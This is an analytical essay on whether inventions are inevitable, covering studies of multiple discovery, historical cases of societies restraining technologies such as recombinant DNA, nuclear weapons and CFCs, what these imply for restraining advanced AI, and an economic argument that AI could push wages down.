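Measuring how common multiple invention is requires a list that also includes inventions with no rival inventors. In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, Brian Potter, who writes about the history of technology, took about 190 major inventions from 1800 to 1970 from a Wikipedia timeline and looked for rival inventors of each. For 105 of them, someone else had at least described a workable mechanism or made a serious attempt. For 72, or 38% of the full list, someone else had succeeded or come close. The rate barely varied between kinds of invention, and he saw no clear change over time.

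Potter tried to exclude copies. Charles Goodyear and Thomas Hancock both developed ways to vulcanise rubber, for instance, but Hancock apparently started only after he got a sample of Goodyear's rubber and worked out how Goodyear had made it. Potter admits that many of these decisions were judgement calls. His figure of 38% is far below "almost all", but it may be too low, because a first success gives everyone else a reason to stop trying.

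Rates of independent discovery are far lower in ordinary research. Matt Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews attempts to measure them, and the table shows the main results alongside Potter's.

| Study | Ideas counted | Share duplicated |
|---|---|---|
| Hagstrom | Scientists' research projects, 1966 | about 2.5% |
| Hill and Stein | Protein structures, 1999–2017 | 2.9% |
| Painter and colleagues | New technical terms in evolutionary medicine, 2007–2011 | 5.6%, probably too high |
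| Ganguli and colleagues | US patents, from disputes decided 1998–2014 | 0.02% |
| Potter | Major inventions, 1800–1970 | 38% |

Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 academics, and 1.2% said someone had already beaten them to the result they were working on. Clancy doubles this figure because the average project is presumably about half finished. Hill and Stein had better data, from structural biology, where researchers deposit a finished protein model in a shared database before they publish. The deposit usually stays confidential until publication, so the records show when two teams were working on closely related proteins without having seen each other's results.

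The patent figure compares 1,329 disputes over who invented something first with some 6.3 million successful applications. It probably greatly understates how often people have the same idea. According to INSEAD Knowledge, scientists can share credit for a discovery, but the patent system gives the whole reward to one team, so an inventor who learns that a rival has filed may never leave a record.

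Differences in the importance of the ideas probably explain most of the gap between 3% and 38%. Many people work on problems they can see are important, so several of them find the answer. In Hill and Stein's data, the most popular cluster of proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the median cluster. Papers on proteins that several teams had solved received 26 citations over five years, compared with 17 for the rest. Eminent scientists also take part in more multiples, and Kelly (2010) reports in *Convergence* that Lord Kelvin was involved in 30.

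Clancy uses these rates to estimate how long the world would wait if a discoverer gave up. If somebody else has a 2–3% chance of publishing the idea in any year, the chance that nobody does within twenty years is 54–67%. If the yearly chance is 10%, which he considers plausible for an important idea, the chance of a twenty-year wait falls to 12%. The average wait would be about 40 years at 2.5% and 10 years at 10%.

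Clancy acknowledges that these are extrapolations. He assumes that the yearly chance stays constant, although it might rise as related discoveries fill in the gaps, or fall as researchers move on to other subjects. He concludes that the main body of knowledge would survive the loss of any one discoverer, but that its finer details could easily have been different. He worries most about ideas whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, because few people are looking for them. Potter is less worried because his list includes some such inventions and the rate of multiples is still high, but he calls this weak evidence.

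### When the discoverer is missing

Wars have occasionally cut scientists off for long enough to show what each side would find by itself. After the First World War began, journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and the share of citations going to the other side's papers fell by 85% from its prewar level. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, whose study Clancy reviews, compared the titles of papers from the two sides. The titles had been about as similar as those of papers from within one country, at least for the United States, but they grew less alike every year of the war.

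The Cold War lasted longer. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck on one problem for 20 years and asked everyone in the United States who might know the answer before he learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a great deal of work on such problems. But Clancy finds no clear sign that access to decades of Soviet work transformed American mathematics. That might be because the most important ideas had already reached the United States, or because Americans had found them independently.

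Early deaths offer a cleaner test because their timing doesn't depend on the state of a field. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied what happened to research areas when eminent life scientists died prematurely. The scientists' collaborators published about 40% fewer papers in the area, as PBS's *Does science advance one funeral at a time?* reported, while output from everyone else rose by about 8%. Within five years, these newcomers had made up the whole loss. But their papers drew on a different body of earlier research and were disproportionately likely to become highly cited.

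Inventions can also come late when nobody has died. Potter later used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to estimate how much earlier people could have made each of a wide range of inventions. Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026) reports that most could not have come much earlier. Powered flight, for example, needed a light and powerful engine, which put the earliest feasible date in the late 1880s, and the Wright brothers flew in 1903. The stethoscope, general anaesthesia and reinforced concrete, however, came long after they were possible. An AI model's estimates about history deserve some suspicion. But even if they are all correct, an invention that came about fifteen years after it was possible counts as prompt by this standard, and a delay that long would be enormous in AI.

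Penicillin fits Merton's second condition well. The eleven years between Alexander Fleming's observation and the first serious attempt to make a drug came at the end of a much longer delay. Grace notes that people had seen moulds, other fungi and plants hold back bacteria many times over thousands of years, and had done so little with it that the effect still counted as a discovery in the 1920s. Her source for this history is a private conversation, so it isn't the firmest evidence. A determinist could reply that chemists in 1928 couldn't yet purify such an unstable substance. That may explain part of the delay, but not why hardly anyone tried when bacterial infections were killing so many people.

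### The same invention in two places

Both sides often cite movable type. Chinese printers had it centuries before Johannes Gutenberg, but they needed type for thousands of characters, while European printers needed only a few dozen letters. So the same basic invention spread quickly in Europe, where it helped raise literacy and circulate scientific work, and had a much smaller effect in China.

Printers at both ends of Eurasia arrived at movable type, and computers now set Chinese as easily as Latin script. A determinist will say that the two technologies have therefore converged, but that took about five centuries after Gutenberg. People who lived in between had the technology that their society's writing system made practical, and the difference would have mattered to them even though it was temporary.

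Clancy argues in *Are Technologies Inevitable?* that technology is, within limits, strongly path dependent, meaning that where it starts has a large effect on where it ends up. Inventors largely work by combining existing things, and the number of possible combinations grows too fast for anyone to try them all. A hundred components can form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. Of the combinations people try, a few get an early lead, often by accident, and then attract the users, money and further research that keep them ahead.

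Clancy thinks there are limits to how much the path of technology could vary, because the useful part of the huge space of possible inventions may be small and people can reach the same regularities of nature by many routes. Inventors can also look ahead, unlike biological evolution. He suspects that the major kinds of technology would turn up sooner or later if history ran again, but that people can do a lot to change their timing, order and details. This is a judgement based on many studies, since nobody can rerun history to test it.

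### Decisions that don't wash out

Even if most decisions make little difference in the long run, a few might matter a great deal. On 26 September 1983, Soviet warning systems reported that five American nuclear missiles were approaching. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm and didn't report an attack. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, Vasili Arkhipov cast the only vote against firing a nuclear torpedo from a Soviet submarine. Some opponents of determinism use these cases to argue that influence is extremely unequal, and that one person's choice can sometimes lead to a completely different future. If there are enough such choices, they think, possible histories should diverge rather than converge.

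Petrov's decision concerned the use of a weapon. The bomb, the missiles and the faulty warning system already existed, so he could not have affected whether people invented them. His case is strong evidence against fatalism and against the idea that a technology determines its own effects, but it is hardly any evidence against the claim that inventions arrive whatever anyone decides. It does bear on Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, which assumes that development continues, because a nuclear war could have ended development for a very long time.

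Large shocks don't always make histories diverge, either. After a star scientist dies, other people enter the field and the total amount of research recovers. But when a small accident gives one design an early lead and everyone adopts that design, the accident's effect grows. Whether effects fade or grow depends on the technology, and we can't settle that by listing more accidents.

Defenders of inevitability reply with a materialist argument that people must produce things to live, so they keep looking for better ways to do it. They hold that accidents affect how long inferior technologies last, but that the superior technology eventually wins and this process leads to automation. On this view, unequal ownership is the real restriction on human agency, because the owners of a technology decide how fast to deploy it and who benefits.

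The rejoinder is right that even if a technology's invention is inevitable, control over its use can still be undecided. But the need to produce explains only why people want to save labour, and they can do that in many ways. The argument also relies on hindsight, because any technology that changed the world can look necessary afterwards. If a delay of any length counts as a detour, no history could disprove the claim that the invention was inevitable.

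### Whether, when and in what form AI arrives

Advanced AI is among the inventions that have the most groups ready to carry on if one stops, because many people can already see how valuable it might be. If one company gave up, its rivals would still have their own staff, chips and plans. The history of invention therefore supports the claim that someone will develop advanced AI if it is possible and research goes on freely. But Merton's second condition still applies. If investors and scientists came to fear such a system enough to turn their attention elsewhere, the record of multiples would be only weak evidence that someone would develop it.

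The evidence on timing is much thinner. Barnett and colleagues infer from the revenue of the chip company Nvidia that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available only around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. That is quick, but it is a single case, which they picked after it had succeeded. Nvidia's revenue can help show when enough chips existed, but it can't show when the training methods were ready, or how much later someone else would have trained such a model if OpenAI had spent its money on something else.

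The time other developers take to match the leader doesn't answer that last question, because it measures how fast companies copy. A company that catches up after a few months hasn't shown that it would have got there alone. It may have read the leader's papers, hired its engineers or tested its products, and it knows that the thing can be done, which is valuable information when the experiment is expensive. An open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, makes following easier still. These developers are partly in Hancock's position with the sample of rubber. Without any leader, the wait could be much longer, and its length affects what a leading company could achieve by holding back.

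History is least conclusive about what form advanced AI will take. Developers might build one general system or many narrow ones, release the parameters or keep them private, and work out how to control such systems before or after making them powerful. The evidence is fairly good for Barnett and colleagues' claim that roughly the same technologies will arrive whatever anyone chooses, but it is mixed for their claim about the order in which technologies arrive and poor for their claim about the manner. If early leads last in AI, as Clancy thinks they do in technology generally, the first developers' choices may be hard to reverse.

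## When have societies held back a technology they had reason to want?

Lists of inventions include only things people made, so they don't show how often people decided against making something. Maas and Grace have each compiled a list of technologies that people held back. The lists overlap but have different criteria for inclusion.

Maas's list is broader. Its 160 or so candidate cases include delay, restraint and abandonment, whether chosen by one actor, agreed by several or imposed by outsiders. He also rates how strong the restraint was and how well each case might transfer to AI, though he calls these ratings subjective. Some examples in his Verfassungsblog essay involve no decision to hold anything back. Weavers did without the flying shuttle for five thousand years, until 1733, apparently because nobody saw the opportunity. English investors ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries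 because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Other cases were deliberate. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological "death dust" weapons, and the bomb that the physicist Edward Teller planned, 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, was never built.

Grace looks for technologies of substantial economic value that people research or adopt drastically more slowly than they could, because of concerns about safety or ethics. A technology can qualify even if people still use it. Her list includes fracking, genetically modified food, geoengineering and much medical research. For example, she says that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the bacteria killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. She presents the list as a guess, and wonders whether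 some of the weapons on it are useful enough to belong there.

AI Impacts, a research group that Grace co-founded, later set a stricter test. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for actors who gave up substantial value they could have expected to capture themselves, because of harms that wouldn't directly affect them. A technology can be worth far more to society than to any one actor. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, estimates that deliberately infecting volunteers to test covid vaccines might have made the vaccines available more than a month sooner, which would have been worth billions or trillions of dollars. But it isn't clear that Pfizer or Moderna could have captured much of that value. Korzekwa considers this uncertainty the biggest reason to doubt that his cases show strong resistance to temptation.

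Maas thinks such lists probably understate how common restraint is. People remember the weapons that states built and the treaties that failed, but designs that nobody built get little mention, if anyone recorded them at all. Historians may also assume that an abandoned technology could never have worked.

Readers of his essay raised the opposite problem, that some "restrained" technologies didn't work well enough. Maas suggests that Americans turned away from electric cars because petrol cars seemed more masculine and better suited to touring. One reader thought the far more likely reason was that batteries couldn't compete with the combustion engine until recently. Another replied that the two explanations are hard to separate, since more demand for electric cars would have brought more investment in batteries.

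We can't tell from the lists which bias is larger. The most informative cases are those where the technology clearly worked, or soon would have, and somebody clearly wanted it.

### Biologists pause their own experiments

In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, planned to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, who taught her on a summer course, feared that the bacteria could spread cancer, and she gave up the experiment. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes how another of Berg's students, John Morrow, helped to clone animal DNA in bacteria in the summer of 1973. Within about two years, then, Morrow had helped to do much of what Mertz had given up.

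On 26 July 1974, Berg and his colleagues called for a wider pause in a letter asking scientists everywhere to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different species. According to Time's *Doomsday*, the request covered work with animal tumour viruses and work that would make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. Many scientists protested, but Berg recalls in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (2004) that everyone complied. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California, with 16 journalists present, and decided that the research should resume under strict rules.

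The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued those rules in July 1976. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes four levels of physical containment, the highest of which required airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on the way out. There were also three levels of biological containment. At the second, researchers had to use bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. The NIH funded the vast majority of the research, so it could punish a breach by withholding money. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) points out that private companies without NIH funding complied voluntarily. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) credits the European Molecular Biology Organization with a key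 part in the guidelines on both sides of the ocean.

The full pause lasted only seven months, and people kept trying to commercialize the technology throughout. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic techniques in November 1974, during the moratorium. Herbert Boyer, one of the inventors, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976, and researchers at his university broke the new rules while racing to clone the insulin gene. The scientists also had a selfish reason to be careful. *Trust in Science* quotes Berg recalling that they feared a public debate would bring "crippling restrictions" on their field.

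Scientists later relaxed the rules because the dangers turned out to be minimal. Berg doubts that the same approach would work for newer disputes. In 1974 the researchers raised the alarm themselves and settled the matter before a permanent opposition could form. He thinks economic self-interest and irreconcilable moral views now get in the way.

### Copying and editing people

Scottish scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. Nobody is known to have cloned a person since. Technical difficulty is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018. No binding worldwide treaty forbids human cloning, but national laws, professional norms and widespread revulsion have been enough to prevent it so far.

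The restraint on heritable genome editing, which changes an embryo's genes in a way that the child can pass on, has had one famous breach. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had created the first gene-edited babies, whose CCR5 gene he had altered to protect them from HIV. A Chinese court convicted him in December 2019 of practising medicine illegally and sentenced him to three years in prison (Zou, Li and Tao, 2025, *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*). China then changed its civil and criminal codes to prohibit implanting edited embryos. *An ethical framework for human genomic enhancement in China* dates the new criminal provisions to March 2021.

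The prohibition is unusually broad for one that no government organised. Zou and colleagues cite a 2020 survey of 96 countries, in which 70 had clear policies against heritable editing and none allowed it. But some scientists have become more open to the idea. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research moved heritable editing from its "prohibited" category to "currently not permitted".

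Companies are now testing how firm the prohibition is. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* describes three startups that want to edit embryos. One of them, Manhattan Genomics, closed after its founders fell out, and co-founder Cathy Tie started another, Origin Genomics. In NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026), Tie says she hopes to persuade Congress to lift its ban on the FDA considering such experiments. The bioethicist R. Alta Charo fears that clinics will open in countries with looser rules and attract "genome-editing tourism".

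Most couples at risk can instead have a clinic screen their embryos and implant one without the harmful gene. This doesn't work for everyone. Nicole Ezra, who carries a mutation that causes bowel cancer, got a single healthy embryo from several rounds of IVF and then miscarried. She and her husband have invested in Origin.

### Weapons under treaty

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but nine have them today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, let the five states that had already tested a bomb keep their weapons in return for a promise to pursue disarmament. The other members promised not to acquire any and accepted international inspections in exchange for access to civilian nuclear technology. Making the explosive material takes large industrial plants, and suppliers can refuse to sell nuclear equipment to states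 they distrust.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty has had serious failures. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three have the bomb. Iraq ran a secret programme while it was a member. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. But states have undertaken or considered about 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them, according to Verfassungsblog. Sweden, which belonged to no military alliance, gave up its programme in the 1960s. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them. The treaty was only one reason governments stopped, along with cost, American pressure and American promises of protection.

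The Biological Weapons Convention came into force on 26 March 1975 and prohibits states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. Imperiale and Casadevall count 188 member states and report no documented case in fifty years of one state attacking another with a biological agent. They call the treaty a remarkable achievement, although it has no verification system, partly because weapons programmes are hard to identify.

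The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's main sponsors, secretly expanded its programme after signing, so the absence of attacks doesn't show that states obeyed the ban on development. It hid much of the programme inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments grasped the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Korzekwa cites Soviet biological weapons research as the best example he can think of where a government secretly did something most people consider unethical.

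### Reactors and refrigerators

Nuclear power spread around the world from the 1950s, but some rich countries later turned against it. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives three examples: the cancellation of a plant at Bodega Bay in California in 1964, Italy's referendum in 1987, and Germany's decision in 2011 to close its reactors. The last two followed the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima. AI Impacts estimates that by resisting nuclear power, countries forgo $1 billion to $10 billion a year and lose 1,000 to 10,000 lives, since other fuels cause more deaths. Korzekwa says the cost has sometimes reached tens of billions of dollars a year.

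Restrictions on building reactors also stopped the technology from improving. Until about 1970, each doubling of total nuclear capacity cut the cost of a new plant by a roughly constant fraction. After 1970, regulation and public opposition reduced the number of plants and experiments, so engineers had fewer chances to learn. Korzekwa says safety oversight has made American plants ten times as expensive to build. Costs in France rose much more gradually. High costs then gave governments and companies another reason not to build.

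Some countries restrained nuclear power strongly and others very little. Italy gave up its reactors but could import electricity from France, which had kept its own.

Efforts to restrict chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) came closer to worldwide success, though AI Impacts lists CFCs only as a plausible case that it hasn't investigated. Manufacturers used these cheap, stable chemicals in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

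Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. It first required rich countries to halve their consumption of CFCs. Later amendments required rich countries to stop producing them by 1996 and developing countries to stop by 2010, with a few exemptions. Richer members paid for poorer ones to switch, and members stopped trading CFCs with states outside the treaty. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined. It helped that a few large companies made most of the world's CFCs and that scientists could detect cheating by measuring the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

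Some substitutes for CFCs were not ready when governments acted. DuPont, the largest manufacturer, stopped looking for alternatives around 1980, when new rules seemed unlikely, and resumed in 1986. The prospect of a ban gave companies a reason to develop substitutes, which made the ban easier to bear.

### Controls that failed

Barnett and colleagues use three historical cases to argue that people can't hold back a technology that offers a unique advantage. In the oldest case, Catholic monarchies of the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries licensed and censored the printing press but couldn't stop the growth of Protestantism.

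This case is weaker than it looks, because most of these monarchs wanted printing. They used presses for their own laws and propaganda, and tried to control what other people printed. Francis I of France did ban printing altogether in January 1535, after Protestants put up posters attacking the Mass, but he gave way within weeks. Censorship also worked better in some places than others. Protestantism almost disappeared from Spain and Italy, though probably more because of persecution than licensing. So rulers failed to hold back the press, but had some success in limiting how people used it.

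Britain tried to keep its industrial lead by stopping machines and skilled workers from leaving. Parliament began passing such laws in the eighteenth century, earlier than the early-nineteenth-century date Barnett and colleagues give for the ban on exporting machinery. Engelsberg Ideas' *ASML and the West’s technology dilemma* calls the laws' effect mixed. Samuel Slater, from Derbyshire, started work in a cotton mill at ten and learned how to use the water frame, a new kind of spinning machine. In 1789 he left for the United States, having memorized the design, and he soon had a water-powered spinning mill running in Rhode Island. Parliament let artisans emigrate freely from 1824 and repealed the ban on machinery exports in 1843.

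In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a munition, so exporting it required a licence. Phil Zimmermann wrote an encryption program called PGP and released it in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Barnett and colleagues say the government prosecuted developers, but prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for three years and dropped the case without charging him. The government also promoted the Clipper Chip, which would have encrypted phone calls while letting officials obtain the keys, but hardly anyone wanted it. By 2000 the government had lifted most of the export restrictions. Until then, American companies had shipped deliberately weakened software to foreign customers, so the controls slowed the spread of good security for several years.

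### The nine cases side by side

The table compares the cases on features that might explain how long restraint lasted. The entries are rough judgements, and historians could dispute several.

| Technology | Substitutes | Speed of advantage | Capable actors | Visibility of cheating | Chokepoint | Duration of restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Few | Fast | Many laboratories | Low | NIH funding | 7 months, then rules |
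| Human cloning and heritable editing | Embryo screening, for most couples | Slow for countries, faster for clinics | Many laboratories | Medium | Weak | Decades, with one known breach |
| Nuclear weapons | An ally's protection, for some | Fast | Dozens of states | Fairly high | Enriched uranium and plutonium | Since 1970 for most states |
| Biological weapons | Other weapons | Uncertain | Many states | Low | Weak | Since 1975, with a huge Soviet breach |
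| Nuclear power | Coal, gas, dams | Slow | Dozens of states | High | Reactor suppliers and licences | Decades, in some countries |
| CFCs | Yes, after some research | Already profitable | Few large makers | Fairly high | Chemical companies | Since 1987 |
| Printing | Copying by hand | Fast | Many printers | Low | Weak | Weeks for the French ban |
| Textile machinery | Older machines | Fast | Several countries | Low | British artisans, at first | Decades in law, with many leaks |
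| Strong encryption | Weaker encryption | Fast | Many programmers | Low | None once code was online | Under ten years |
| Advanced AI | Disputed | Probably fast | Few now, perhaps many later | Disputed | Advanced chips | No lasting limit yet |

Barnett and colleagues predict that restraint will last only where people have good substitutes or the payoff is slow. Their own examples, nuclear power and cloning, fit well. All three failed controls also fit, because nothing else worked as well and users benefited quickly. Recombinant DNA had few substitutes and offered fast rewards, and scientists only managed to delay it.

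Barnett and colleagues say that a technology is easy to constrain when substitutes are "readily available". CFCs fit this rule less neatly. Companies developed some of the substitutes because governments were about to restrict CFCs, so someone applying the rule in 1980 could have concluded that a ban was hopeless.

Heritable genome editing would benefit a country only slowly, but a clinic could charge parents as soon as it had a product. The case supports Mechanize's argument if only national advantage counts. If private profit counts too, it is evidence that laws and norms can hold back a technology with a quick payoff, at least while people doubt that it is safe.

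Most of the states that considered building nuclear weapons decided against it, and they didn't all fall behind. This makes nuclear weapons the hardest case for Mechanize, even though they are its main example. Barnett and colleagues correctly point out that many countries built them because nothing else is comparably powerful. They could also reply that the states that decided against the bomb had a nuclear-armed ally's protection as a substitute. That explains West Germany and Japan fairly well, but it doesn't explain South Africa, and it explains Sweden only if informal hopes of American help count as a substitute.

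Nuclear weapons are evidence that somebody will build a decisive weapon, but also evidence against the claim that everyone who can build one will. The United States built the bomb first, and eight other countries have it now. A ban that fails to stop the first builder may still stop most of the others, and the number of builders can matter a great deal.

The ease of copying explains the nine cases about as well as substitutes do. Slater could rebuild a machine from memory, and anyone could easily copy Zimmermann's program. Nobody can make a nuclear weapon without the explosive material, however well they understand the design. In the table's largest known violation of a weapons treaty, inspectors had no right to look, and a weapons laboratory could pass for a medical one. With only nine cases, chosen because they are famous, we can't say which explanation is better. Several features also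 occur together. For example, a technology that needs rare materials usually has few capable makers, who are easier to watch.

### Where AI fits

People disagree about whether advanced AI has an adequate substitute. Barnett and colleagues think tools that assist workers can't match systems that replace them. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, disagrees. He argues in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (2024) that people could get nearly all the benefits they really want from AI without making systems much more capable than those of early 2024. He proposes hard limits on the computation used to train and run AI systems. Developers have since gone well past the early-2024 level, but he could make the same argument with a higher limit.

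Each side is right about a different situation. A gas power station works just as well when the country next door has a reactor, but an army or a company with weaker AI may be at a serious disadvantage if its rivals have stronger AI. Weaker AI is therefore a much better substitute when everybody accepts the same limit, so a government might keep to a shared limit that it would never adopt alone.

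AI looks hard to restrain partly because developers can build and sell it quickly. *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* argues that a developer can train and deploy an AI system within a year and probably break even a few years later, much sooner than the builder of a nuclear power station. Verfassungsblog names several features that helped states and companies give up technologies in the past, including a long development path with no profitable product along the way. AI developers, by contrast, can sell each model while they work on the next.

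The best reply is that profits from today's models don't prove that advanced AI will give its owner a quick and overwhelming advantage. In Roussel and colleagues' 2026 model of an AI race, moderate doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence makes a pause easier to sustain. Maas also listed public aversion among the factors that had helped hold back technologies in the past, but in 2022 he thought it was absent or weaker for AI. That may be changing, since Roussel and colleagues argue that people increasingly see AI as dangerous.

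The number of actors able to build advanced AI changes over time. Aguirre says that the computation used in the largest training runs grew by a factor of 100 million in ten years. As long as the most capable systems keep requiring more computation, few companies can afford to compete. But researchers also find ways to get the same performance from less computation, so the number of actors who can reach any fixed level of performance rises.

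Large training runs need huge data centres, which use too much electricity to hide easily. In that respect, AI looks more like nuclear weapons than biological ones. However, Korzekwa points out that a data centre training an AI model may be difficult to tell apart from one updating a search engine, whereas a reactor is recognisable even when half-built. Inspectors might be able to tell what a data centre is being used for, but nobody has yet shown that this could work between rival states.

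The chokepoint in chipmaking is the most encouraging factor for advocates of restraint. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Western governments restrict their export. Engelsberg Ideas compares these restrictions with Britain's old laws against exporting machinery. The comparison is useful, but ASML's machines are harder to copy. Samuel Slater rebuilt British spinning machines in America from memory, which nobody could do with an ASML machine because it depends on thousands of specialised suppliers. But export controls give a rival a strong reason to develop its own supply, as Britain's laws did, so the chokepoint may not last.

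A trained model is much easier to copy than the chips that trained it. Its parameters are a computer file, and once someone publishes or steals them, governments have little power to stop copies from spreading, as the United States found with the encryption software PGP. So controls on AI are most likely to work before training, when a developer still needs scarce chips and a large building, much as a nuclear weapons program needs scarce material and large facilities.

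Even a good score in every column might not be enough. Korzekwa notes that the harm from most past technologies grew with how much people used them, so two nuclear power stations are about twice as worrying as one. With AI, a single powerful system might put the whole world at risk. Many people count it as a success that only nine countries have nuclear weapons, but a treaty that let nine AI developers go ahead would have failed if one developer's mistake could cause a global catastrophe.

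## Which social problems would follow whoever builds advanced AI?

If restraint fails and someone builds advanced AI, some of the problems people expect would arise even with a careful, public-spirited builder. Others would arise only because rivals were racing, or because engineers and legislators made avoidable choices.

Some of the problems cars cause would happen whoever made them. Drivers hit pedestrians because heavy machines move fast near people. Other problems come from competition, as when people buy a bigger car than they need in order to be safer in a crash with somebody else's big car. And exhaust fumes contained lead for decades because oil companies added it to petrol, until governments banned it.

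Two thought experiments can sort the problems of AI by cause. Suppose that one organisation has the only advanced AI, and that no companies or countries compete in using it. If a problem goes away, competition was causing it. Suppose instead that engineers design AI differently, or that legislators pass different laws. If a problem goes away, it came from particular designs or laws. The problems that remain in both cases follow from the existence of cheap machine intelligence, and only those will arise whoever builds it.

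Most problems have several causes, so it is usually better to test their parts separately. The test also assumes that people use advanced AI on a large scale. If they built it but never used it, they would avoid nearly all of these problems.

### Falling wages

One of the founders of Mechanize has made the simplest case that human labour could lose most of its value. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that can replace people in every task, including physical work and any new jobs that appear later. He starts from a standard formula for an economy's output:

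*Y* = *A* × *L*ᵃ × *K*ᵇ

Here *L* is the amount of labour, *K* the amount of capital (such as factories and railways), and *A* the level of technology. The exponents *a* and *b* are positive and add up to 1 or less. In a competitive market, an employer pays a worker roughly what one more worker would add to output, which is *a* × *A* × *L*ᵃ⁻¹ × *K*ᵇ. As long as *a* is below 1, more labour lowers wages if nothing else changes. If AI can do everything a person can, adding a million AI workers affects wages just as adding a million people would.

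As illustrative values, let *a* be 0.6 and *b* be 0.3. They add up to less than 1 because output also depends on land, which nobody can make more of.

| What grows | Wage (100 at the start) | Output (1 at the start) |
|---|---|---|
| Labour × 10 | 40 | 4 |
| Labour and capital × 10 | 79 | 8 |
| Labour and capital × 10, technology × 2 | 159 | 16 |
| Labour and capital × 1,000, technology × 2 | 100 | 1,000 |
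| Labour and capital × 1,000,000, technology × 2 | 50 | 500,000 |

Wages fall furthest in the short run if AI workers multiply much faster than the equipment they use. Barnett thinks this is plausible, because the world's supply of computing power doubles every few years, while doubling the American railway network would be a huge task. But AI could also help build equipment and invent things. Since the Industrial Revolution, better technology has more than made up for the effect of population growth on wages, and Barnett thinks it could keep wages up for many years after AGI arrives.

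He doesn't expect this to last, because technology has physical limits. Even at 1% growth a year, productivity would increase by a factor of about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, more workers and machines have to share the same land and energy, and wages fall. Before the Industrial Revolution, wages couldn't stay below what people needed to survive, because some people starved and labour became scarce again. AI workers would remove that lower limit, since they could keep working at any wage that covered their running costs.

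Barnett guesses there is a 1 in 3 chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. Economists often object that people will always have a comparative advantage in something, meaning a task they would give up less to do than machines would. Barnett agrees, but points out that this guarantees only that both sides gain from trade, not that people can earn enough to buy food.

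The argument is better at showing what could happen eventually than when. We can infer little about 2045 from a limit that we might reach in thousands of years, and the 20-year figure depends on whether technology and capital keep up with the number of AI workers, which we can't learn from the formula. The argument also makes a very strong assumption, that AI can replace people in every task. If customers will pay extra for a human nurse, priest or musician, those wages could rise as the economy grows, though nobody knows how many such jobs there would be.

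Evidence from the labour market so far is mixed. In August 2026 the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, but they found no widespread displacement. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard studied 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations and found that chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or hours. Their surveys date from 2023 and 2024, when AI could do much less. The gap among young workers is worrying, though it doesn't by itself prove that AI is the cause. None of this tests Barnett's prediction, because a machine that does someone's whole job competes with them, even if a tool that does half of it can make them more valuable.

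Even a developer with no rivals would push wages down if it rented out a billion cheap AI workers. So the pressure on wages comes from cheap machine intelligence, provided that it can replace people. Competition affects how quickly employers switch to it. Legislators could reserve some jobs for humans, but employers would then be paying people for work that machines could do for less, which is a kind of welfare.

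### Living without a wage

Falling wages don't have to make people poor. In the example, a tenfold increase in the labour supply cuts wages by 60% but quadruples economic output. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to make most people vastly better off, because they will live on investments, property and government payments instead of wages.

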